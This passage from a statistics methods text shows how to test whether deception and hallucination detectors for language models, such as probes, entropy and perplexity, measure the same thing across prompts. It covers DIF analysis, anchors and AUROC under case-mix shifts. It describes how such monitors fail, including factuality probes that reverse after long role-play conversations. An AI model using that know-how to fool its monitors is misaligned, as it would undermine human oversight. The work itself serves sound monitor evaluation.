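Other critics reject the requirement itself, arguing that a latent variable exists only as part of a statistical model, so "true differences" have no meaning apart from the observed scores and the constraints an analyst chooses. When invariance fails, different constraints give different answers, as they do in the constructed example. The estimated fall in η is 0.50 when the probe's intercept is free. When all intercepts are equal, it is 0.68 by maximum likelihood and 0.71 if the analyst gives equal weight to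 each detector's error. The fit shows that one detector's scores are inconsistent with those of the other three, but it can't show which scores reflect η correctly.

The critics also object to setting items aside. An item that behaves differently in one group may be measuring part of the concept, so removing it from the comparison could narrow what the researcher measures. With more than two groups, partial invariance can also mean that different pairs of groups are compared on different sets of items. Suppose a study of five prompts frees the probe's intercept under one prompt and perplexity's under another. The comparison between those two prompts then uses only disagreement and stated doubt. A pair that includes only one of those prompts uses three detectors, and a pair that includes neither uses all four.

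The force of these arguments depends on what the researcher claims. It is true that the average of these four scores fell by 0.525, whether or not invariance holds. But a shift in the probe's intercept is no evidence that the model's answers became less false. The objection that true differences have no independent meaning is also weaker for falsity than for attitudes or personality, because a researcher can look up whether Sydney is the capital of Australia.

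The objection is harder to answer for dishonesty, where there may be no agreed criterion outside the detectors. A careful analyst would then report the change in η under several reasonable sets of constraints. If the estimates are all falls of 0.50 to 0.71, the conclusion that η fell doesn't depend on which set is used, unless all the detectors have shifted together. If some estimates are positive and others negative, the scores alone can't show which prompt produced more dishonest responses.

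## Finding the detectors and questions that behave differently

The tests of equal loadings and intercepts fit one model to all the detectors together. Differential item functioning (DIF) analysis takes one item at a time and compares how it behaves in two conditions among responses matched on the latent variable η.

The item can be a detector or a question. For a detector, the analyst might check whether a probe flags fewer step-by-step answers than expected from the other detectors' scores. Questions can be examined the same way, since a detector may work equally well under two prompts on most questions and fail on a few.

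### Matching the responses

Suppose the item is a probe's flag, which is "yes" when the probe's score exceeds a fixed threshold. The analyst puts the other detectors' scores on the scale of one condition, adds them up for each response, and sorts the responses into bands by total. Within each band, the probe should flag the same share of responses in both conditions.

The analyst should do this separately for true and false answers. The matching score is imperfect, so a score band may contain mostly false answers under one prompt and mostly true ones under the other. An accurate probe would then flag more responses under the first prompt, and the analyst would mistake that difference for DIF.

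The matching detectors must also reflect the same latent variable as the probe. Educational Testing Service's *DIF primer* gives the example of a mathematics test with many algebra questions and few geometry questions. Matching people on the total score mostly matches them on algebra, so a fair geometry question may show DIF. Similarly, a deception probe may show DIF if the analyst matches responses on three uncertainty scores.

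It is less clear whether the matching score should include the item being tested. With only four detectors, it seems safer to leave out the probe being tested, because it would supply a quarter of the total and a shift in it would move responses into different bands. Scott, Fayers and colleagues (2010), in *Differential item functioning (DIF) analyses of health-related quality of life instruments*, recommend including the item, because earlier studies found that this made DIF detection more accurate.

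### A constructed example

A model might give 300 false answers directly and 300 after step-by-step reasoning. Each condition would have 100 answers in each of three bands of the matching score.

| Matching score | Direct answers flagged | Reasoned answers flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2.11 |
| Middle | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 2.00 |
| High | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 2.67 |

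The odds of a flag are the number of flagged answers divided by the number of unflagged ones. In the middle band, the odds are 40/60 for direct answers and 25/75 for reasoned ones, so the odds ratio is 2.

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure combines the bands into a common odds ratio. Henninger, Debelak and Strobl (2022), in *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, give the formula as

α = Σ(AⱼDⱼ/Tⱼ) / Σ(BⱼCⱼ/Tⱼ),

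where, in band j, A and B are the flagged and unflagged direct answers, C and D are the flagged and unflagged reasoned answers, and T is the total. Here each T is 200. The numerator is 4.75 + 15 + 16 = 35.75 and the denominator is 2.25 + 7.5 + 6 = 15.75, so α = 2.27. Among false answers with the same matching score, the odds of a flag are more than twice as high for direct answers as for reasoned ones.

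A chi-square test shows whether chance could explain this. If the condition made no difference, direct answers should receive half the flags in each band, or 7.5 + 32.5 + 70 = 110 in total, but they received 130. The variance of that total under the null hypothesis is 25.1, so the statistic is (20 − 0.5)²/25.1 = 15.2, where 0.5 is a continuity correction. This is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level.

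### When is DIF large?

ETS converts the odds ratio to a scale called delta:

Δ = −2.35 ln α.

In the example, Δ = −1.93. The negative sign means that the probe flags fewer reasoned answers than direct ones.

Testing companies sort items into three classes by the size of delta. *Beyond the Score* describes their use in medical board exams, with a recommended minimum of 200 people per group. Henninger and colleagues state the rules this way:

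- Class A, negligible DIF: |Δ| is at most 1, or does not differ significantly from 0.
- Class B, medium DIF: everything that is in neither A nor C.
- Class C, large DIF: |Δ| is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1.

A delta of 1 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.53, and a delta of 1.5 to an odds ratio of 1.89. For class C, the analyst has to show that the DIF significantly exceeds the limit for class A, not just zero.

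The example is close to the border between classes B and C. The standard error of delta is 0.49, and the formula Henninger and colleagues use to test |Δ| against 1 gives a p-value of about 0.03, which puts the probe in class C. *What is the information in the DIF analysis output?*, a guide to item-analysis software, instead requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio to exceed 1.53 for class C. Here it is 1.51, which puts the probe in class B.

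The rule for class C is also strict in practice. *A Review of ETS Differential Item Functioning Assessment Procedures* (Zwick, 2012) found that it often misses DIF even in large samples. Testing companies set these limits for exam questions, and a letter grade matters less to someone running a monitor than the differences in flag rates. An analyst should therefore also report those differences, which are 5, 15 and 20 percentage points in the three bands.

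### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In the example, the odds ratio is similar in every band, so the DIF is uniform. DIF is non-uniform if the odds ratio changes with η. In the extreme case, the direction reverses, and the probe flags direct answers more often in one band and reasoned answers more often in another.

The Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio can miss a reversal. Suppose the probe flags 40 direct and 25 reasoned answers in one band, but 25 direct and 40 reasoned answers in another. The odds ratios are 2 and 0.5, and the common odds ratio is exactly 1.

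Logistic regression can detect both kinds. Scott and colleagues write the model as

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁θ + β₂g + β₃gθ,

where p is the probability of a flag, θ is the matching score, and g is 0 for direct answers and 1 for reasoned ones. A nonzero β₂ with β₃ = 0 means uniform DIF, and a nonzero β₃ means non-uniform DIF. The analyst can test the two coefficients together and then separately, or run only the separate tests, which performed better in some simulations.

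With the three bands coded as −1, 0 and 1, the example gives β₃ = −0.17 with a standard error of 0.29, which is no evidence of non-uniform DIF. Without the β₃ term, β₂ is −0.82, which again corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.27.

Researchers often measure effect size by how much the terms for g increase R², the share of variation the model explains. Published cutoffs vary widely. Scott and colleagues report one system with cutoffs of 0.035 for a moderate effect and 0.070 for a large one, and another with cutoffs of 0.13 and 0.26.

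Extra noise in a probe under one prompt can cause non-uniform DIF in its flag even if the loading is unchanged. The noise pushes some low scores above the threshold and some high ones below it, so flags become more common in the low band and less common in the high band.

### Scores instead of flags

A flag discards most of the information in a score, so it makes sense to test the score as well. Psychometricians have extended these methods to items with several grades. Thayer and Zwick (1994), in *Evaluation of the Magnitude of Differential Item Functioning in Polytomous Items*, discuss Mantel's extension of the test to ordered scores, and Zwick, Thayer and Mazzeo (1997), in *Describing and Categorizing DIF in Polytomous Items*, evaluate the standardized mean difference. For a detector with continuous scores, the latter would be

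SMD = Σ wⱼ(s̄ⱼ₁ − s̄ⱼ₀),

where s̄ⱼ₁ and s̄ⱼ₀ are the detector's mean scores for reasoned and direct answers in band j, and wⱼ is the share of reasoned answers in that band.

An ordinary linear regression avoids the bands:

s = β₀ + β₁m + β₂g + β₃gm + ε,

where s is the probe's score and m is the matching score. The coefficient β₂ now measures uniform DIF in the units of the probe's score, and β₃ measures non-uniform DIF.

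Noise in the matching score can produce DIF where there is none. In the constructed example of a drop in scores, the probe has a loading of 0.8, the other three detectors have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, and the mean of η falls by 0.5 under prompt B. About 78% of the variance in the sum of the other three scores comes from η. If two responses have the same sum but come from different prompts, their expected η still differs by 22% of 0.5, or 0.11, because the best estimate of η for each response is pulled towards the mean for its own prompt. Multiplied by the probe's loading, this gives an apparent drop of 0.09 even if the probe's intercept hasn't changed. The true intercept shift in the example is −0.60, so the regression estimate would be −0.69.

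The SIBTEST procedure includes a correction for this problem. Matching on a factor model's estimate of η also helps if the model allows the two conditions to have different means.

### Anchors

To separate differential item functioning (DIF) from a real difference in the responses, the analyst needs items that behave the same way in both conditions. Psychometricians call these items anchors. When a probe is the item under study, the detectors in the matching score serve as its anchors.

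Choosing an anchor item that itself has DIF distorts the estimates for the other items. *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) gives an example with five items of equal discrimination, which is the counterpart of equal loadings. The items' intercepts differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Anchoring on the last item changes these differences to −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0, and raises the estimated difference between the groups' latent means by 0.8. The three items without DIF now appear to have it, and the item with the most DIF appears to have none, even though both sets of values predict exactly the same data.

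An analyst can avoid choosing an anchor by assuming that most items have little or no DIF and picking the solution with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. In this example, that means subtracting the median effect, which is 0, so the method recovers the original values. When the discriminations aⱼ differ, the method uses the median of the ratios δⱼ/aⱼ, weighted by aⱼ, where δⱼ is item j's intercept difference.

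For the four detectors, this rule gives the right answer when only the probe has shifted. Three of the ratios are −0.5 and one is −1.25, so the weighted median is −0.5. But the rule also gives an answer in the earlier case where the detectors split two against two, and the scores alone were not enough to tell whether η had fallen by 0.5 or 1.25. The probe and stated doubt, which imply the larger fall, have a combined weight of 1.7, compared with 1.3 for the other pair. The weighted median is therefore −1.25, but only because the probe and stated doubt have higher loadings, which is no reason to trust them more.

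### Purification

If the analyst doesn't know which detectors are free of DIF, the usual approach is purification. The analyst matches responses on a score from all the detectors, tests each detector for DIF, drops the ones that show it from the matching score, and tests again. A two-step version stops there, and an iterative version continues until two rounds in a row flag the same detectors.

Henninger and colleagues firmly recommend purification, citing studies that detected more DIF with it. But Zwick's review found that purification helps when most of the DIF goes in one direction and can hurt when the DIF is balanced, because the biases in an unpurified score then cancel out. Zwick still advises purification when the pattern is unknown. In a later simulation study, *An Investigation of the Efficacy of Criterion Refinement Procedures*, Zwick, Ye and Isham (2013) also warn against assuming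 that purification always makes the results more accurate.

Purification can do little with four detectors, because removing one from a three-detector matching score leaves two and makes the score noisier. Scott and colleagues consider purification less suitable for short scales for this reason, and suggest investigating the causes of the DIF directly.

They also warn of "pseudo-DIF", where one item's DIF makes other items appear to have DIF in the opposite direction. When the matching score includes every item, the estimated log odds ratios sum to roughly zero. If the probe's log odds shift by 0.8 and those of three other detectors don't change, the estimates might be 0.6 for the probe and −0.2 for each of the others. With only two detectors, the estimates would be equal and opposite, and the analyst couldn't tell which detector had changed.

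A purified set can be stable even when its members are faulty. Each round measures DIF against the current anchors, so if most detectors are faulty, purification can remove the sound ones and leave faulty ones whose results agree.

### When the matching scores have shifted too

DIF analysis is circular because the analyst judges the probe against the other detectors, which the new prompt may also have affected. If all the detectors shift together, none of them will show DIF. The scalar test can't detect this shared shift either.

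A shift in the matching score alone can make a sound probe look faulty. Suppose step-by-step reasoning makes answers longer, which raises the other three detectors' scores without changing η. A step-by-step answer in the middle band then has a lower η than a direct answer in the same band, and the probe should flag it less often. In the constructed example, moving up one band raises the log odds of a flag by about 1.71, and the gap between conditions is 0.82, so all of the apparent DIF would be explained if reasoning inflated the matching score by about half a band.

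Identical prefilled answers can help distinguish these explanations. If the same 300 false answers appear in both conditions and η is falsity, η must have the same distribution in both. A shift of half a band in the matching score would then change how many answers fall into each band. In the example, each band has 100 answers in both conditions. Unless the analyst sampled the answers to make these counts equal, this is evidence that the matching score has not shifted and that the DIF is in the probe.

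With self-generated answers, equal numbers would be much weaker evidence, because a real fall in η could have cancelled out the inflation in the matching score. Separating true answers from false ones reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because false answers vary in how suspect they are.

### Questions as items

To look for DIF in questions, the analyst rearranges the data so that each row is a model, or a model with one wording of the prompt, and each column is a question. Each entry records whether the detector flagged the answer. To test a question, the analyst matches rows on how many of the other questions were flagged, then checks whether the detector flags that question at different rates between conditions.

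Scott and colleagues suggest at least 200 respondents per group, which is easy to reach if each row of data is a response but difficult if each row is a model. Ten wordings for each of 20 models would give 200 rows per condition, but rows from the same model are not independent. When the answers are prefilled and their truth is known, a simpler analysis is to compare how much the detector's score changes on each question with how much it changes on the other questions.

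Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide suitable data for this approach in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used yes/no questions to build factuality probes for Gemma 3 27B. They paired each question with both answers and applied the probe to the activations on the "Yes" or "No" token. To summarize how well a probe worked, they subtracted its score for the non-factual answer from its score for the factual one, then summed the differences over all the questions. This margin is positive when the probe separates the answers correctly and negative when it reverses them.

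Lampinen and colleagues began with a prompt that announced "opposite day" and then gave two questions with deliberately false answers. By the end of this prompt, a probe trained without it had a negative margin, even on basic science questions. Perhaps the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give rather than which was factual. The researchers therefore trained new probes on questions with and without the prompt, always labelling the answers by their factual truth.

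They then tested the new probes after two longer conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. The margin stayed roughly the same on generic questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, but became negative on questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?"

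The model's answers changed in a similar way. Its accuracy on general facts was 99.0% without a conversation and 95.0% after the chakras conversation. On questions about chakras, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero.

Replaying a script from another source had a similar effect to a conversation with Gemma itself, so the reversal doesn't depend on the model having written the conversation. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth as the model switched sides. Two science fiction stories, one of them about a language model gaining consciousness, had much weaker effects. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role the model is playing. This fits the persona tests, where some probes' rankings also reversed.

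### Generic questions as candidate anchors

Lampinen and colleagues do not analyse their results as DIF, so what follows is an interpretation. If η is the factuality of an answer, the generic questions are candidate anchors, because the probe separates their answers about equally well before and after the conversation. The questions about the conversation's topic show non-uniform DIF. Before the conversation, the probe's score rises with η, but afterwards it falls as η rises. A uniform shift can't explain this reversal, because it would add the same amount to both answers' scores and leave the margin between them unchanged.

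Because of the same cancellation, a stable margin suggests a stable loading but doesn't show whether the intercept is stable. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted scores for the two answers separately, scores in the consciousness conversation had drifted towards "non-factual" for all answers. The generic questions could therefore anchor a comparison of loadings, but the analyst would have to check the intercepts separately.

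The generic questions include some about the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Accuracy on these fell from 90.0% to 63.3% after the chakras conversation, so it would be better to exclude them.

A question that works as an anchor in one comparison may fail in another. When a user told the model that it had been under evaluation and the model criticized its own earlier answers, the margin on topic questions partly recovered but the margin on generic questions dropped. The model still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a factuality direction without labels, often did worse than chance on generic questions after a long conversation.

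Lampinen and colleagues chose the probes' layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in the target conversations, which may have made those questions look more stable than they are. They found similar results across the later layers, though, so this choice probably doesn't explain the contrast between the generic and topic questions.

### Testing hundreds of questions

Testing 200 questions at the 5% level produces about ten false alarms on average, even if no question has DIF. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, which prevents most false alarms but also misses real DIF. The less strict Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05 divided by the number of tests, and flags every item up to that point. This keeps the expected share of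 false alarms among the flagged items to about 5%.

Neither correction accounts for choosing the anchors from the same data. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the selected anchors may still contain DIF, and that later tests may then exceed their nominal false positive rate.

One safeguard is to test the selection procedure on simulated data with planted DIF, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) did in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*. For their anchors, they chose the 40 harmful prompts that differed least between English and nine other languages. Their model let the anchors differ slightly between languages instead of forcing them to be equal.

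### Two studies of benchmark questions

Two recent studies show how common DIF can be in questions for language models. Both measure whether models answer correctly, not how detectors score the answers, so their percentages don't apply to hallucination or deception detection.

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether translation changes how hard a question is relative to the others. They gave the mathematics benchmark MGSM to 102 models in 11 languages and the general knowledge benchmark Global MMLU to 103 models in seven. As anchors, they used the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages. After the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, an average of 48.3% of the tested MGSM questions and 31.8% of the tested Global MMLU questions showed differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English.

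The MGSM figure leaves out the anchors, which are the most stable questions by design. If none of the 63 anchors had DIF, the share with DIF among all 250 questions would be about 36%. The share also varied by language. On MMLU, it was 69% for Swahili and between 21% and 27% for the other five languages. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, so they could detect uniform DIF but not non-uniform DIF.

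Questions could rank similarly in difficulty across languages and still show differential item functioning (DIF). Difficulty rankings were more consistent across languages for questions in science and medicine than for those in other fields. Yet 45.1% of questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics showed DIF, the highest share of any MMLU subject area.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) looked for DIF between five model families, such as Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. To avoid choosing anchors (the questions with the least DIF) and testing them on the same data, they split the models into halves by owner, the person or organization that published them. They chose anchors using one half, in three rounds of purification, and scored the other half's models on those questions. Then they swapped the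 halves.

Keeping only the half of the questions with the least DIF hardly changed the overall rankings (Kendall's rank correlation with the full benchmark was between 0.900 and 0.948). But it often changed the order of models from different families whose scores had been within one percentage point of each other. On four of the five benchmarks, between 30.9% and 47.1% of these pairs switched places, compared with a typical 11.4% to 25.2% for random sets of questions of the same size and similar composition. On the fifth, WinoGrande, removing the questions with the most DIF made no more difference than removing questions at random.

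Differential item functioning (DIF) between families explains only part of the switching. On the four affected benchmarks, pairs from the same family also switched places about 10 percentage points more often than with random questions, though the difference was larger for pairs from different families. No family consistently gained from the change.

Zheng and Yang also looked for what the questions with DIF had in common. Two language models labelled 250 of these questions and 250 matched controls for features such as spatial reasoning, without being told which questions had DIF. None of the features reliably distinguished the two groups, even though many of the same questions had shown DIF in both halves of the models.

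## Which failures invalidate which comparisons of detector accuracy

Some comparisons of a detector's accuracy can still be valid when it fails an invariance test, depending on which parameter changed and what the researcher wants to compare.

### AUROC from the measurement model

Suppose a detector follows the measurement model s = τ + λη + ε, where the loading λ is positive and the residual ε is normally distributed. Suppose also that η is normally distributed among true answers and among false answers, with variance ω² in each class and a mean that is Δ higher among false answers.

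The difference between the scores of a random false answer and a random true one has mean λΔ, because the intercept τ appears in both and cancels. Each score has variance λ²ω² + θ, so the difference has twice that variance. AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ(λΔ / √(2(λ²ω² + θ))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Dividing the top and bottom by λ gives an equivalent form:

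AUROC = Φ(Δ / √(2(ω² + θ/λ²))).

The detector affects this expression only through θ/λ², its noise relative to its loading. Δ and ω² describe the case mix, meaning how hard it is to tell the true answers from the false ones. The expression doesn't depend on the share of answers that are false.

*Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* (Austin and Steyerberg, 2012) gives a general version that lets the two classes have different variances. In a sample of 9,298 heart attack patients, it predicted an AUROC of 0.760 for age as a predictor of death within 30 days, and the observed value was 0.759. In the paper's simulations, the approximation was worst for strongly skewed variables, so it should suit raw probe scores better than entropy over ten samples, which is zero for many responses.

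### Changing one thing at a time

In a constructed example, a detector has λ = 1 and θ = 0.5 under prompt A, and the answers have Δ = 1.5 and ω² = 0.5. Scores within each class then have variance 1, and the AUROC is Φ(1.5/√2), or 0.856. If the intercept and the mean η of true answers are both zero, a threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of true answers and 44% of false ones.

Each row below changes something under prompt B and leaves the rest as it was. The last column gives the true positive rate after the analyst resets the threshold to flag 5% of true answers again.

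| Change under prompt B | AUROC | False positives, old threshold | True positives, old threshold | True positives, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.856 | 5% | 44% | 44% |
| Intercept falls by 1 | 0.856 | 0.4% | 13% | 44% |
| Loading halves | 0.749 | 1.9% | 13% | 24% |
| Loading halves, residual variance falls to a quarter | 0.856 | 0.05% | 4% | 44% |
| Gap Δ shrinks to 1.0 | 0.760 | 5% | 26% | 26% |

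The intercept shift does not change AUROC but makes the old threshold nearly useless. The same may have happened to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probe when they read it two layers later.

Halving the loading while quartering the residual variance leaves θ/λ² unchanged. This is the same as expressing the score in a larger unit, like switching from centimeters to inches. The detector fails the test of equal loadings, but its AUROC doesn't change. A researcher who only wants to know how well the detector ranks answers under each prompt can ignore this failure.

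In the last row, the detector is unchanged but the false answers are less suspect than before, and AUROC falls by almost as much as it did when the loading halved.

### A worse detector or harder cases?

Many different changes can each produce an AUROC of 0.760, including a fall in the gap to Δ = 1.0, a rise in the residual variance from 0.5 to 1.75, and a fall in the loading from 1 to 0.53. The analyst can't tell from the two AUROCs alone which of these happened.

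Statisticians face the same problem when they apply a medical risk model to new patients. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) simulated a model with a single predictor and an AUROC of 0.92. When the new patients varied less than the original ones, the AUROC fell to 0.88, although the predictor's effect was unchanged. When the new patients varied more and the predictor's effect was a third weaker, the AUROC stayed at 0.92. A permutation test based on the change in AUROC flagged a problem in 18% to 39% of the samples where the model was still valid, and in at most 3% of those where it had become worse.

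Nieboer and colleagues recommend comparing the observed AUROC with a benchmark, the AUROC expected if the model's predicted probabilities are correct for the new patients. The analyst draws random outcomes with those probabilities and computes the AUROC for the simulated outcomes. A model of death after brain injury had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it. It reached 0.68 in a second trial, where the benchmark was 0.69, and 0.69 in a third, where the benchmark was 0.74. The AUROC fell by a similar amount in both, but only the fall in the third trial suggests that the model's coefficients were wrong there.

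This benchmark can mislead when applied to detectors because it assumes that a given score implies the same probability of falsehood in both conditions. If the gap between true and false answers shrinks, a high score becomes weaker evidence of falsehood. In the constructed case where only Δ changes, with equal numbers of true and false answers, the benchmark is about 0.83 and the observed AUROC is 0.760, so the analyst would wrongly attribute the shortfall to the detector, which works as before.

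The factor model provides a more suitable benchmark. Suppose that under prompt B the loading halves and the gap shrinks to 1.0, so that the AUROC falls from 0.856 to 0.673. Combining A's loading and residual variance with B's gap gives an AUROC of 0.760, which attributes 0.095 of the drop to harder cases and 0.088 to the detector. Changing the detector first gives an intermediate AUROC of 0.749, which attributes 0.076 to the cases and 0.107 to the detector. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher should report both.

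To estimate Δ and ω² in a common unit, the analyst needs other detectors whose loadings are equal across prompts, though partial invariance may be enough. But if every detector's loading changes by the same proportion, the metric test can't detect the change, and it will appear in the factor model as a change in the cases.

Identical prefilled answers are simpler: if η is falsity, any change in AUROC beyond sampling error comes from the detector.

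How much counts as case mix also depends on how η is defined. If η is only whether an answer is true or false, all false answers have the same η, so η doesn't vary within a class and the gap can't change. Differences in how obvious the falsehoods are then become part of the residual, and a harder set of questions would count as a change in measurement. The example treats η as a matter of degree, which suits uncertainty or dishonesty better than falsity.

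The formula also implies that if several detectors reflect the same η, a change in case mix moves all their AUROCs but can't change their order, which depends only on θ/λ². *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared the rankings of uncertainty scores across datasets and models. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.09 to 0.13 with the model fixed, while the correlation between models was 0.30 to 0.71 with the dataset fixed.

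Harder questions alone would not change the rankings this much if the measurement model held. Either the scores' noise or loadings changed between datasets, or the scores reflect more than one latent variable. Sampling error probably contributed, since scores with similar AUROCs easily swap ranks. The paper also found that the worst performers kept their ranks more consistently than the best.

### Pooling the conditions

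Some researchers combine the responses from all conditions and compute one AUROC. This mixes comparisons within a condition with comparisons between conditions. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, show that the pooled figure is a weighted average of both kinds:

pooled AUROC = Σ P(g | false) P(h | true) P(a false answer from g outscores a true answer from h),

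where the sum runs over every pair of conditions g and h, including pairs of a condition with itself.

In the constructed example, suppose prompt B lowers the intercept by 1, half of the responses come from each prompt, and half of the answers under each are false. The four parts then have equal weight. The two within-prompt parts are both 0.856. A false answer from A outscores a true answer from B with probability 0.961, because the shift widens the gap between them, but a false answer from B outscores a true answer from A with probability only 0.638. The pooled AUROC is the average of the four parts, 0.828, which is lower than the AUROC under either prompt.

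Unequal base rates can push the pooled AUROC above or below the AUROC within each prompt, which is 0.856 throughout. If 80% of the answers under A are false but only 20% under B, most false answers also have the higher intercept, and the pooled AUROC rises to 0.915. With the base rates reversed, it falls to 0.721. Janes, Longton and Pepe illustrate the same problem with a simulated medical marker measured at two centers. Pooling understated the marker's accuracy when the centers had equal shares of cases and overstated it when the shares differed.

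Separate AUROCs can also hide poor ranking between groups, which shows up when the pooled AUROC is split into within-group and between-group parts. Kallus and Zhou trained a score on criminal justice data to rank people who did not reoffend above people who committed a violent offence. Its AUROC was 0.737 among Black defendants and 0.701 among white defendants. But it ranked a Black defendant who did not reoffend above a white defendant who committed a violent offence with probability only 0.604, compared with 0.813 for a white defendant who did not reoffend and a Black defendant who committed a violent offence. A detector with similar AUROCs under two prompts could likewise rate true answers under one prompt as more likely to be false than false answers under the other far too often.

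A gap between these cross-condition figures doesn't prove that measurement has changed. If η really fell by 1 for both true and false answers under prompt B, the pooled AUROC would also be 0.828. Passing the scalar test therefore doesn't make pooling safe.

Some detector studies pool their datasets, as *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) does to compute overall AUROCs for hallucination detectors. Pooling can change a ranking even within one dataset. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) used cross-validation, which repeatedly fits a detector to part of the data and scores the rest. On one of seven datasets, a method called Gated Hybrid ranked first with an AUROC of 0.731 when the paper averaged the AUROCs of the separate parts. When the paper pooled the scores from all the parts instead, Gated Hybrid had an AUROC of 0.688 and another method ranked first with 0.728. This is probably because each refitted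 version of Gated Hybrid put its scores on a slightly different scale.

The right summary depends on how a monitor will use the scores. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that when doctors choose whom to treat within one hospital, the ranking of patients within that hospital matters most. Similarly, if a monitor has a separate threshold for each prompt, the relevant AUROCs are those within conditions. If one threshold must cover all traffic, the pooled AUROC is more informative, as long as the test data contain the conditions and base rates expected in use.

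### Why invariant measurement conflicts with equal calibration

Suppose a detector is fully invariant, the distribution of η for true answers is the same under prompts A and B, and so is the distribution for false answers. The only difference is that half of the answers are false under A and a tenth are false under B. A developer wants to convert each score into a probability that the answer is false.

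With the starting values of the constructed example, Bayes' theorem gives

log odds of falsehood = ln(p/(1 − p)) + 1.5s − 1.125,

where p is the share of false answers. An answer that scores 1.5 has a 75% probability of being false under prompt A, but only 25% under prompt B. A conversion table built under A would badly overstate the risk under B, although the detector works in exactly the same way.

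Lowering the detector's intercept under B by about 1.46 would make the same conversion correct for both prompts, so a score of 1.5 would mean 75% in both. But equally suspect answers would then get lower scores under B, which violates measurement invariance. Equal calibration is therefore no evidence that a detector measures the same thing in two conditions.

The developer wants what psychometricians call predictive invariance, which means that people with the same test score, rather than the same η, have the same expected outcome whatever group they belong to. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, credit Roger Millsap with proving that, apart from some unusual cases, measurement invariance and predictive invariance can't both hold in the standard one-factor model if the groups differ in η. They also describe a perverse remedy like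 the lowered intercept above. When groups differ only in their latent means, adding items biased against the lower-scoring group can make a test predictively invariant.

The conflict comes from measurement error, which pulls the best estimate of η towards the group's average. If the score had no error, knowing the group would not improve the estimate.

A difference in calibration can also have several sources at once. *High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) examined how admission tests predicted grades at 176 American colleges and universities. At the same level of the latent variable, Black students scored on average nearly a third of a standard deviation lower than white students on the SAT mathematics test. This intercept shift may explain part of the known difference between groups in how test scores relate to grades. But nearly a quarter of the statistically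 significant differences in prediction intercepts stopped being significant after correcting for measurement error in the predictors. Researchers who find that a detector's calibration differs between two prompts should consider intercept shifts, measurement error and differences in base rates.

In some settings calibration survives and AUROC changes. van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, relates this to the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, a disease causes the symptoms that a doctor observes. If the disease becomes more common but its symptoms don't change, the AUROC stays the same and calibration suffers. In prognosis, present characteristics such as age and cholesterol cause a later heart attack. If the patients become older but the risk at each age doesn't change, calibration holds and the AUROC changes. (Van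 Amsterdam's use of "case mix" includes the base rate, which the term does not cover here.)

A deception probe looks more like diagnosis if the decision to lie produces the activations that the probe reads. Entropy over sampled answers may be closer to prognosis, because the model's uncertainty about a question helps cause the error. Harder questions might then change the AUROC of entropy without changing its calibration. This is only an analogy, and a prompt could affect both the score and the truth of the answer, in which case both AUROC and calibration might change.

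Van Amsterdam checked the theory against published validations of heart disease models and found that, as predicted, the AUROC varied more for prognostic than for diagnostic models. But only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic, so the comparison is weak. The theory also implies that if both AUROC and calibration stay the same in a new setting, the setting probably wasn't different enough to test the model.

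### Equal error rates at a cutoff

Borsboom and colleagues prove that an invariant detector generally doesn't make errors at the same rate in every condition. They call equal error rates selection invariance, which requires equal true positive and true negative rates, and also that a positive or negative result is equally likely to be right in each condition.

Their numerical example has two groups of suitable candidates. In one group, 80% have η = 1 and 20% have η = 2, and in the other group the proportions are reversed. Each candidate's test score is η plus noise, which has the same distribution for everyone, and the test accepts anyone who scores above zero. It wrongly rejects 16% of candidates at η = 1 and 2% of those at η = 2, regardless of group. Yet the overall rate of wrongful rejection is 13% in the group with more candidates near the cutoff and 5% in the other.

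When the gap shrinks to 1.0, the constructed detector's measurement parameters stay equal and its false positive rate stays at 5%, but its true positive rate drops from 44% to 26% because more false answers fall below the threshold. This drop is not evidence that the detector is biased. Lowering the threshold to catch 44% of false answers again would raise the false positive rate to 13%, so no threshold can restore both rates.

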